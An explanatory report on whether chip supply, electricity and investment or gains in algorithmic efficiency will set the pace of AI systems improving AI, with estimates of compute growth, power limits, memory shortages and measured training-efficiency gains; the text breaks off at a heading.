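# Whether compute and electricity limit AI self-improvement, or algorithmic efficiency outruns them

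## How AI improves AI, and where compute enters

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the research that makes the next AI systems better at research. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already use their existing models for much of the work of building new ones. How fast the loop can run is a major unknown in AI forecasts, because the research needs specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Some researchers expect the supply of chips and power to limit the loop's speed. Others expect better methods to get so much more out of existing chips that the supply stops mattering for a time.

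METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI systems, found that some writers apply the term to any feedback from a model's abilities to the next model's improvement, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to run without people or to make growth faster than exponential. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a standard between these two. A system must help build a successor that is itself better at improving AI, either because it needs less work for a similar gain or because it gets a bigger gain from the same resources, and this must continue from one successor to the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI agents, human staff, automated graders and data centres can form this loop together, so it doesn't require a program that edits its own code.

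### Once round the loop

Companies train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, by using software to adjust billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. Further training rewards the model for completing tasks. Researchers work on the model's structure, the training data and the learning method.

A round of the loop starts when a model proposes a change to that recipe, such as a different mix of data. It writes the code and trains small models with and without the change, because testing every idea at full size would take too much compute. The company collects the changes that work, tests them together at larger sizes, and uses them in the final training run of a new model. The new model then runs the next round. If it picks better experiments or makes fewer mistakes than the previous model, that round takes less time or improves the recipe more.

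OpenAI completed part of such a turn in 2026 with its model GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol works with a "draft model", a small helper that guesses several words ahead so that Sol can check them all at once. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the helper's size and structure, then launched its training and stepped in when hardware failed or the training became unstable. The new helper made text generation more than 15% more efficient. Sol also rewrote the low-level code that runs on the chips, which, with related improvements, cut the cost of serving the model by 20%. OpenAI doesn't report that these changes made Sol a better researcher, so they close the loop only by letting the same machines run more copies of Sol.

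In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe a more open-ended experiment at Anthropic. The company gave a team of Claude agents an unsolved question from safety research, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to models of production size. This matters here because a method that works on a small model is added to the recipe only after someone has paid to test it on a large one.

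People still do part of the work in every cycle of AI improving AI. At Anthropic, they choose which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to drop an approach.

### Four uses of the same machines

Compute, short for computing power, enters the loop in four places: experiments, final training runs, running the AI researchers, and serving paying users.

Experiments take the largest part of the research budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the training runs that produced released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. At two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the figures were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to trials at various sizes, generating training data, and models the companies never released. Experiments' share of the actual computation is probably somewhat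 lower than their share of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, between runs or after failed jobs.

Running AI researchers is the newest and fastest-growing use of compute. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that internal coding inference, which means running trained models to write code, grew 100-fold in six months as a share of the company's research compute. OpenAI did not publish the share itself, but it must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an older projection of how a leading company would divide its compute once AI does most of the research, gives only 5 to 10% to running the AI researchers and 35% to their experiments. If the real division is similar, the experiments will need several times as much compute as the AI researchers themselves.

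AI companies also use compute to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute in 2025 at about half for research and half for serving users. Anthropic devotes a larger share to research. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, with the share for serving customers estimated at less than a third.

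All four compete for the same machines. Suppose a company has 100 machines and splits them evenly between research and serving users. A 20% cut in the cost of serving, like the one Sol helped to achieve, frees 10 of the 50 machines that serve users. If the company gives those 10 to research, research capacity rises by a fifth without new chips. But OpenAI says demand for its models is growing faster than capacity. If so, new customers may take up the 10 machines first. The company cannot simply turn those customers away, because their payments help to buy the next chips.

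### Compute, efficiency and effective compute

Engineers measure compute in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations, and chip speed in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, has a peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a combined peak of roughly 1.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP per second. Real work reaches only a fraction of the peak; Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% for the main stage of training.

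Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, and it rises with better methods and data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it by the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a method that needs a third as much triples efficiency. By one simple measure in the paper, the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

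Effective compute joins the two:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Both sides of the equation are measured relative to a reference year. A company with three times the chips and three times the efficiency it had in that year has nine times the effective compute, so it can train a model that would have needed nine times the chips under the old methods.

The formula also shows how fast efficiency would have to improve if software were the only source of growth. Suppose a company's stock of chips and its efficiency each triple every year, so that its effective compute grows ninefold. If the stock of chips stops growing, efficiency has to grow ninefold a year to keep the same pace, which means tripling every six months instead of every twelve.

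Multiplying efficiency by compute also assumes that a better method helps equally at every scale, which may not be true. Cunningham and colleagues set out an extreme alternative in which capability equals compute multiplied by whichever is smaller, efficiency or compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising efficiency to 1,000 on the same machines leaves capability at 100, because the better methods have too little compute. They offer this as an illustration, but they also accept evidence from Hans Gundlach and others that past efficiency gains have been greater at large scales. To the extent that future gains follow the same pattern, the product overstates what better methods can do on a fixed stock of chips.

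### Gated, outrun or slowed

Anthropic describes a possible future in which AI systems build their own successors, and the pace depends entirely on the availability of compute or on how fast the systems discover new efficiencies. The dispute is over which of these would set the pace.

"Gated" means that the long-run pace of capability follows the growth of physical compute. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that compute has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. On the gated view, if that factor fell to 1.5 and stayed there, capability growth would slow too, perhaps after a lag, however many AI researchers were at work. Efficiency could still improve, but mostly because each new generation of machines made larger tests possible. A lasting slowdown in hardware growth with no slowdown in capability growth would refute the claim.

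Algorithmic efficiency "outruns" compute and electricity if progress accelerates even when the stock of hardware is frozen. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. One could test for it by holding hardware fixed and checking whether each doubling of efficiency arrives sooner than the one before. Fast progress alone is not enough, because a company might put AI researchers to work, move ten times faster for a year, and then slow down as the remaining ideas get harder to find.

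In the middle case, scarce compute slows the loop without stopping it. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, says that the part of a job that does not speed up limits the speed of the whole. Suppose a research project spends half its time on thinking and writing code, and half on waiting for experiments. AI that does the first half ten times faster makes the project about 1.8 times faster, and AI that does it instantly makes the project twice as fast. Any further speedup requires more machines or experiments that use less compute. Progress is still faster than with human researchers alone and continues for some time on a fixed stock of chips, and every additional chip makes a noticeable difference. Anthropic has already run into a similar limit with human review, since its staff cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

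Both claims can be true at different times. Cunningham and colleagues note that the feedback driving an acceleration can weaken because part of the work runs short of data or machines, or because a method nears its limit. Efficiency gains might accelerate on fixed hardware for a year, then slow to the pace of chip production. Efficiency would then have outrun compute limits that year, even though compute limited progress over the decade. A forecast of either outcome therefore needs dates to be worth testing.

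The world's stock of chips also more than triples each year. Better models earn more money and attract more investment, which pays for more chips, and this loop can speed up progress by itself. Rapid gains in capability during this growth are compatible with all three cases.

### From Good's explosion to the dispute of 2025

The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, extended the argument and popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s. Cunningham and colleagues show that Good was too certain, because an explosion need not follow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, or if the loop runs short of something that intelligence alone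 does not supply.

Hardware was long the sceptics' main example of such a shortage, because even a brilliant machine has to wait for a factory to make its chips. In March 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson answered them in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They assumed that hardware stays constant and argued that software improvements could plausibly sustain an acceleration on their own. They also considered the objections that a fixed stock of machines limits how many experiments can run in parallel, and that training each new generation of models can take months. They replied that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so both obstacles shrink as AI improves. This works as long as experiments that use little compute remain informative. If every advance needs a larger test than the last, the larger tests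 use up the compute saved.

Later that year, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) reframed the disagreement as a measurable question about how readily research labour can replace research compute. They fitted two versions of an economic model to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and the two versions gave conflicting answers. Whitfill also wrote about the question with Anson Ho in "The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments", an article for Epoch AI's newsletter. Cunningham and colleagues cite both pieces for the argument that experiments could hold the loop back if more capable AI researchers are of little use without more machines to test their ideas on.

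## Electricity and chips: how fast computing power can grow

A company that can triple its stock of chips every year has less need for more efficient software. Such growth depends on power stations, grid connections, a few chip factories and a lot of borrowed money, all of which were under strain in 2026.

### From power plant to training run

An AI data centre is a building full of accelerators, chips such as the H100 that do many multiplications in parallel. Transformers lower the voltage of the incoming electricity, power supplies feed the racks of computers, and pumps and chillers carry the heat away. Engineers measure the overhead by dividing the site's total power by the power that reaches the computers. The International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) puts this ratio at 1.1 to 1.2 for the best large sites and 1.5 to 1.7 for older ones. At 1.2, a one-gigawatt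 site has 833 megawatts left for computing.

How much hardware a given amount of electricity can run depends on the age of the chips. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 took up 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is about 1.12 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, or 0.93 kilowatts excluding cooling and other overhead. Most of OpenAI's computing power came from Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100. The following calculation is for a one-gigawatt site with the same mix of chips.

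| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power for the computers | 1,000 MW ÷ 1.2 | 833 MW |
| Hardware it can run | 833 MW ÷ 0.93 kW | about 900,000 H100-equivalents |
| Peak speed | 900,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second | 9 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second |
| Speed in practice | 25% of peak | 2.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second |
| One run of 100 days | × 8.64 million seconds | about 1.9 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |

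The 25% is the middle of Denain and Wu's range of 15 to 35%. Using 15% gives 1.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and using 35% gives 2.7 × 10<sup>27</sup>. The overhead ratio hardly affects the result, because it was also used to calculate the 0.93 kilowatts.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The run in the table is nearly four times as large.

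Older chips would do much less computing with the same electricity. An H100 delivers up to 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per second for each watt, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), and draws about 700 watts at full speed. Accelerators use only about 40% of a site's power, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The rest goes to other computer parts, networking and cooling. A gigawatt therefore runs about 570,000 H100s, and the 100-day total falls to 1.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. A site that opened in late 2026 with only the newest chips should exceed the table's figure, perhaps by 40%.

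At one gigawatt for 100 days, the run uses 2.4 terawatt-hours, only about 0.5% of what the world's data centres used in 2025. But the developer lacks a gigawatt of power in one place on a given date, and the machines to use it. The IEA puts the full cost of an advanced AI data centre at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, so a one-gigawatt centre costs $40 billion to $50 billion.

### How fast compute is growing

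The compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with an uncertainty range of fourfold to sixfold, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard *Trends in AI*.

The world's total computing power grows more slowly. It tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of findings from November 2026, gives growth of 2.6-fold over the latest year. Growth has slowed because growth in chip sales slowed first. The computing power that chipmakers sell each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT set off the boom, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The stock in use is roughly the sum of past sales, so its growth rate moves towards 2.5-fold a year too.

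Training compute can grow faster than the world's stock of computing power for a while, partly because training runs are getting longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that frontier runs get about 1.4 times longer each year. Combined with 2.6-fold annual growth in the stock, that makes training compute grow about 3.6 times a year. To reach 5 times a year, the biggest runs must also gain another factor of about 1.4 annually, mostly by using a larger share of the world's machines. Both sources of extra growth are limited. On the current trend, the longest runs will take a full year by about 2029, and Epoch AI thinks much longer ones are unlikely. The share of machines cannot exceed 100%. Once both limits are reached, training compute can grow only as fast as the stock.

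Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI's own compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If both companies kept up that pace while the world's total tripled each year, a 20% combined share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. For several years, then, a chip shortage would fall mostly on other buyers. After that, the two companies' growth would depend on total chip production.

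Better chips account for part of this growth. The leading accelerators do about 40% more computing per watt each year. The IEA puts the gain at 30 to 40% and says it is slowing because manufacturers are finding it harder to shrink transistors. Most of the growth at the largest sites comes from more electricity. Epoch AI found that the record for power capacity at a single site has grown 2.3-fold a year since mid-2024, doubling every ten months. With the extra power and the 40% gain in efficiency, the largest site's computing power grows a little over threefold a year. The largest site is now Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million by January 2028.

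### Electricity

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, a little over 1.5% of the world's electricity. Earlier in 2026 the IEA projected that they would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. Its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 raised this to about 1,000 under governments' stated policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). Much of the new electricity will come from fossil fuels. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the IEA expects gas to supply about 60% of the electricity for large data centres in the United States in 2030, and coal to supply nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres in China. In the European Union, it expects renewables to cover around 70%.

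In the projection of 950 terawatt-hours for 2030, data centres built mainly around AI accelerators more than triple their consumption from 2025, to about 465 terawatt-hours. Their share of all data-centre electricity would therefore rise from just under a third to about half, and they would account for at least two-thirds of the total increase.

This forecast is modest compared with the growth of compute. Tripling in five years means using about 25% more electricity each year. If each watt also delivered 40% more computing every year, AI compute would grow about 1.75-fold a year, well below the current 2.6-fold. The IEA's figures may be too low. Electricity consumption by AI-focused sites rose 50% in 2025, which by the same method implies that compute grew 2.1-fold. Epoch AI measured a tripling that year, so it and the IEA are probably counting different machines.

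The present rate still looks impossible to keep up until 2030. If computing per watt improves 1.4 times a year, increasing computing power 2.6 times a year requires power capacity to grow about 1.86 times a year. Epoch AI put the capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Five years of such growth would take it to around 660 gigawatts. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the *World Energy Outlook* counts 93 large AI sites with a combined projected capacity of about 50 gigawatts.

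**Grid connections** have the longest wait, five to ten years in many places. Before connecting a large new customer, a grid operator has to study whether the network can carry the load and often has to build new lines. In Texas, the queue of large customers, about three-quarters of them data centres, grew from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to more than 230 in January 2026. The state's record demand was 85 gigawatts. Developers often apply for projects they never build, so the queue is a poor guide to future demand. But the operator has to study every application, which delays the serious ones.

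**Transformers** take two to three years to arrive, and large **gas turbines** take around five. Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, so new buyers wait behind a record number of others.

**On-site generation** lets a developer skip the grid. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) shows 47 gigawatts of gas plants planned beside data centres in the United States. Satellite images suggest that about a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building. Without the grid as backup, a site needs spare generators for breakdowns and sudden swings in load. The IEA calculates that a one-gigawatt data centre would need 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of generators, which would come from the same turbine makers that everyone else is waiting for. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to be running by 2030, which is a large addition to the industry's 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025 but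 small compared with 660 gigawatts.

Despite these delays, Epoch AI finds that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years. They choose places with spare capacity, bring their own generators or pay extra for speed. They can afford this because an AI data centre costs five to ten times as much per kilowatt as a nuclear power station, so even paying for its own nuclear plant would add only 10 to 20% to a developer's costs. This supports the view of Anson Ho and colleagues, in a December 2025 Epoch AI newsletter, that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

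That argument is about price, but paying more doesn't get a turbine delivered this year or persuade a town to accept a data centre. Opponents blocked or delayed 20 American data-centre projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025. OpenAI's Stargate programme had 0.3 gigawatts in operation in April 2026 and should have more than 9 gigawatts by 2029.

### Chips

A factory makes AI processors on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and cuts it into separate chips. Another plant then mounts each processor close to its memory and connects the two, a step called **advanced packaging**. In 2025 packaging lines could not keep up with orders, which limited how many AI chips reached customers.

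By early 2026 the tighter limit was **high-bandwidth memory**, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. The leading systems of 2023 had less than 150 gigabytes of it, and those of 2027 should have more than 1,000. Each gigabyte also takes three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so manufacturers that switch to it make less memory in total. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. Manufacturers' stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. Bringing a new memory factory into operation takes about two years, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

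The IEA also cites an estimate from industry analysts that memory production can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027. With cooling and other overhead, those servers need around 30 gigawatts. If manufacturers reach this limit in 2026 and 2027, the world's AI capacity would grow from 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 60 a year later and 90 the year after that. Allowing for better chips, compute would grow about 2.8-fold in 2026, close to the 2.6-fold growth that Epoch AI measured, and about 2.1-fold in 2027. Memory supply alone would make 2027 the slowest year of the boom so far, even if every site had all the power it needed.

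**The most advanced wafers** come mostly from Taiwan, and a new factory for them takes at least as long to build as one for memory. The wafer supply still seems to have been somewhat flexible in 2026. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second. Because the new chips were more powerful, the computing power it shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. A large customer could evidently still get wafers, packaging and memory, perhaps at the expense of smaller customers.

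War has also disrupted the supply of helium, which chip factories use to cool their equipment and for which they have no equally good substitute. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before the 2026 conflict damaged its plants. Chipmakers kept working by using their reserves and buying from other suppliers. Epoch AI's Josh You judged in April that a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz would probably slow data centre construction but not derail it.

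### Money

The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres. By early 2026 the leading cloud companies had announced plans to invest $715 billion that year, 75% more than the year before. That is well above what the entire American energy sector invests in a year, which is about $600 billion. Epoch AI expects total AI investment to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output.

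Spending explains the growth of compute fairly well. The big cloud companies have increased their investment by about 70% a year, and the computing performance each dollar buys has risen by about 49% a year. Together, these imply that the computing power sold should grow about 2.5 times a year, which matches the growth in chip sales.

Keeping that up requires investment to rise by 70% a year. It would grow from $1 trillion in 2026 to more than $8 trillion in 2030, around 8% of today's world output. Once a company had no more of other people's chips to take over, it could keep quadrupling its compute only if the industry more than doubled its spending every year. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to accelerate the whole economy by then.

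The IEA's lower forecast in effect assumes that spending on data centres levels off. It implies about $3.9 trillion of investment between 2026 and 2030, or $780 billion a year, which is hardly more than the cloud companies alone planned to spend in 2026. Whether spending does level off depends on how investors feel about the returns, and lenders can stop lending much faster than grid operators can build power lines. Investment will absorb almost all of the big cloud companies' operating cash in 2026, and AI companies issued around $200 billion of debt in 2025.

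### Which limit proved tightest

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could become by the end of the decade. They estimated separate limits for electric power, chip manufacturing, training data, and the time signals take to pass through a very large system. Power set the lowest limit, followed by chips. They concluded that a run of about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would probably be feasible.

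That is about 100 times the run in the table above. If computing per watt improves by 40% a year until the end of 2030, a run of that size would need around 19 gigawatts for 100 days, or half that for 200 days. At today's prices per kilowatt, 10 gigawatts of data centre would cost $400 billion or $500 billion. No site that large is close to completion, but the companies' plans for several sites combined are of that order of magnitude.

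Two years on, chips have limited the world's total computing power more than electricity has, and memory has been the tightest part of chip production. Memory makers have sold almost everything they can produce at ten times the old price. The cost of renting an AI chip has risen by about 30% in 2026, which fits a shortage of chips better than a shortage of places to plug them in. Meanwhile, companies have kept opening large sites about two years after starting work. Power has mostly determined where the chips go and how much the owners pay to run them. Morales concludes instead from the *World Energy Outlook* that grids are the real bottleneck, which may well be right for the years after 2027. Memory makers can open new factories in about two years, while a grid connection requested today may not be ready until the 2030s. Sevilla and colleagues' ranking of these limits could still turn out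 correct by 2030.

### Ways round the limits

**Spreading a run over several sites** avoids the need to find ten gigawatts in one place. Each site trains its own copy of the model on part of the data, and the sites regularly exchange updates to keep the copies in sync. Companies already do this on a smaller scale. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters of machines, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In an October 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, Sevilla and Anton Troynikov worked out how a ten-gigawatt run could use about a dozen sites across thousands of kilometres. They expect companies to build multi-gigawatt sites before resorting to this.

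The method could make the largest run about ten times larger than a single one-gigawatt site allows. It doesn't increase the world's total compute, since it needs the same number of chips and slightly more electricity. This limitation matters for self-improvement because most research compute goes to experiments, and thousands of small experiments can already run wherever there is spare capacity.

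**Flexible loads**, such as data centres that agree to cut their demand when the grid is busiest, can sometimes connect years earlier. Grids are built to meet demand in the few peak hours of the year, so they have spare capacity most of the time. A data centre that shuts down completely for 50 hours a year loses 0.6% of its computing time, far less than it gains by connecting three years early.

Batteries make the bargain easier, since a site can run on them when it isn't drawing power from the grid. AI sites need batteries anyway, because a server's power draw can swing by more than half its rated load within a second, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency thinks data centres could have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030. This flexibility can relieve the grid for much of the decade, but it does not produce extra electricity over the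 year or increase the supply of memory chips.

**AI-assisted chip design** is the one way around the limits on computing power that is itself part of the self-improvement loop, because better AI could produce better hardware for AI. Google has used it for several generations of its TPU chips. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), by Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues, describes a system trained to arrange the large blocks of a chip to keep wiring short and power consumption low. In less than six hours, it produced layouts that the researchers judged as good as or better than those engineers had spent months on. Other chip designers have disputed how well the system compares with conventional software. In 2025, Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit, and Google adopted the simpler version for an upcoming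 TPU.

These savings are real, but the yearly 40% gain in computing per watt already includes them. Suppose AI designers raised that gain to 60%. With the same growth in power, the world's compute would grow 3-fold a year instead of 2.6-fold. That would be very valuable to the companies, but it would arrive slowly. A new design still has to be manufactured, fitted with memory and packaged, and the new chips then have to replace or join millions already bought. AI can shorten the months of design but has much less effect on the years of construction. On present evidence, it makes the hardware side of the loop somewhat faster, but the pace still depends on the factories.

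### Slower growth and no growth

None of these limits would stop compute from growing. Last year's chips still work this year, so the total stock grows as long as manufacturers make new chips faster than old ones fail.

The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including some that owners had not yet installed. At the latest growth rate, it will have around 50 million at the end of 2026, 30 million of them new. If yearly investment then stays at its 2026 level and each dollar keeps buying 49% more performance every year, chipmakers would sell the equivalent of about 45 million H100s in 2027 and 67 million in 2028. Ignoring chips that wear out, the stock would nearly double in 2027 and reach about 400 million by the end of 2030, eight times its size at the end of 2026. Its yearly growth would fall from 2.6-fold to just under 1.6-fold. If performance per dollar also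 stopped improving after 2026, the stock would still more than triple by the end of 2030.

Even during this slowdown, AI researchers would have far more machines for their experiments each year than the year before, so continued progress would not show that software had outrun hardware.

Even if chip production stopped completely, a lot of computing power would remain. At a quarter of their peak speed, 50 million H100-equivalents can perform about 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in a year, enough for 200 training runs the size of the one in the table, or for one such run and very many experiments.

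## Training efficiency: how the gains are measured and how large they are

If chip production stopped, better training methods would have to supply all further growth in effective compute. Published estimates of how fast those methods improve range from no gain to 50-fold a year. Much of the disagreement comes from how much compute researchers give the old and new methods when comparing them.

### From two curves to one number

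Researchers usually compare training methods by pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. With any one method, loss falls in a regular way as compute grows, and the plot of loss against compute is called a scaling curve. Nobody can predict text perfectly, so the curve falls towards a floor above zero.

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which compute would have to increase for the old method to match it. Researchers calculate it by choosing a level of loss and dividing the compute the old method needs to reach it by the compute the new method needs.

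Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted curves to two designs of neural network. The LSTM, a standard design for language models before 2017, reads text one word at a time and carries a summary forward. The Transformer, which replaced it and underlies today's large language models, can look back at all the earlier words at once. With C for training compute in FLOP, the curves are:

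LSTM: loss above the floor = 39.7 × C<sup>−0.067</sup>

Transformer: loss above the floor = 86.2 × C<sup>−0.093</sup>

Solving each equation for C gives the compute needed at three levels of loss.

| Loss above the floor | LSTM needs | Transformer needs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 8.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP | 1.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP | about 7 |
| 2.5 | 8.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP | 3.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP | about 25 |
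| 1.5 | 1.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | 8.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP | about 200 |

The paper gives slightly higher gains of 7.9 and 29 for the first two rows, probably because the published exponents are rounded. The third row is an extrapolation far beyond anything the researchers trained.

The same invention is worth 7, 25 or 200 depending on where one draws the line. To halve its loss above the floor, an LSTM needs about 31,000 times more compute, while a Transformer needs about 1,700 times more, so every halving multiplies the gain by 18. Setting the two equations equal gives the gain as a function of the LSTM's compute:

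gain ≈ C<sup>0.28</sup> ÷ 4,200

Ten times more compute makes the gain 1.9 times larger. If the two exponents were equal, C would cancel out and the gain would be the same at every scale. A gain that grows with compute, like the Transformer's over the LSTM, is scale-dependent.

The measured gain also depends on which old method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that discovers nothing new and trains the same design, an advanced kind of Transformer, with more compute each year. Its efficiency seems to rise 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays at twice that of a plain Transformer.

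### Taking the 22,000-fold gain apart

In 2024 Anson Ho and others estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They compared the training compute and performance of hundreds of models from those years. The gain averages about 2.5-fold a year, though their estimate of the trend was slightly faster, with efficiency doubling every eight months.

Later models in this kind of comparison had both better methods and much more compute, so it is hard to tell from historical records which of the two caused the improvement. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this could cut the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

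Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the gain by experiment. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers set by training), swapped one component at a time for an older counterpart, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The biggest gain, 1.87-fold, came from moving normalisation (a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range) earlier in each layer. A better optimiser, the rule that adjusts the parameters during training, gave 1.67-fold, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44-fold. Most other changes gave less than 1.2-fold.

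Multiplying all these gains together, including the one from switching from LSTMs to Transformers, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. Removing one component at a time also disrupts how it and the others work together, so each component looks more important than it was. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T. Forecasts of total progress that multiply gains from separate papers will probably overshoot for the same reason.

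The team also included rough figures from other studies for changes it could not test: twofold for mixture-of-experts models (which run only part of the network for each word), threefold for better data, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into pieces. These bring the total to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

The team looked for the missing factor at larger scales in a second set of experiments. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to 20 or 30 million parameters, and got the two curves above. They also trained a "retro" Transformer with older components. Its exponent was almost the same as the modern Transformer's (0.089 against 0.093), so years of refinements had barely changed how Transformers benefit from scale, while the switch from LSTMs to Transformers had made a large difference.

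The other scale-dependent gain in the study came from correcting a rule of thumb for how to split compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any increase in compute into a larger model. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate, which is now known as Chinchilla scaling. The earlier advice wasted little compute at the sizes Kaplan's team had tested, but the waste grew with model size.

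Extrapolated to the compute of a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the results are:

- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with Transformers
- 3.7-fold from Chinchilla scaling
- 2.6-fold from everything that works equally well at all scales

The product is about 3,360, or 11.7 doublings. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of those doublings. The 22,000-fold estimate is about 6.5 times as large as this product, and better data could explain some of the difference.

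The 3,360 figure is very uncertain. The experiments used less than about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per model, so the extrapolation covers a factor of more than 10,000 in compute. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller than the team measured, the total could be anywhere from 485 to almost 36,000. Better settings for large LSTMs might also narrow the gap, since few people have tried to scale LSTMs up carefully.

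The small-scale result is more reliable because it needs much less extrapolation. For someone training with 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have increased training efficiency only about 20-fold. Hardware improved about 32-fold over ten years, assuming the usual doubling every two years.

The study may even understate how much depends on scale, because it counts mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies in which this gain grows with compute, though they disagree about its size. One estimated a 7-fold gain at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and the other estimated 20-fold at 10<sup>20</sup>.

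### Gains inferred from benchmark scores

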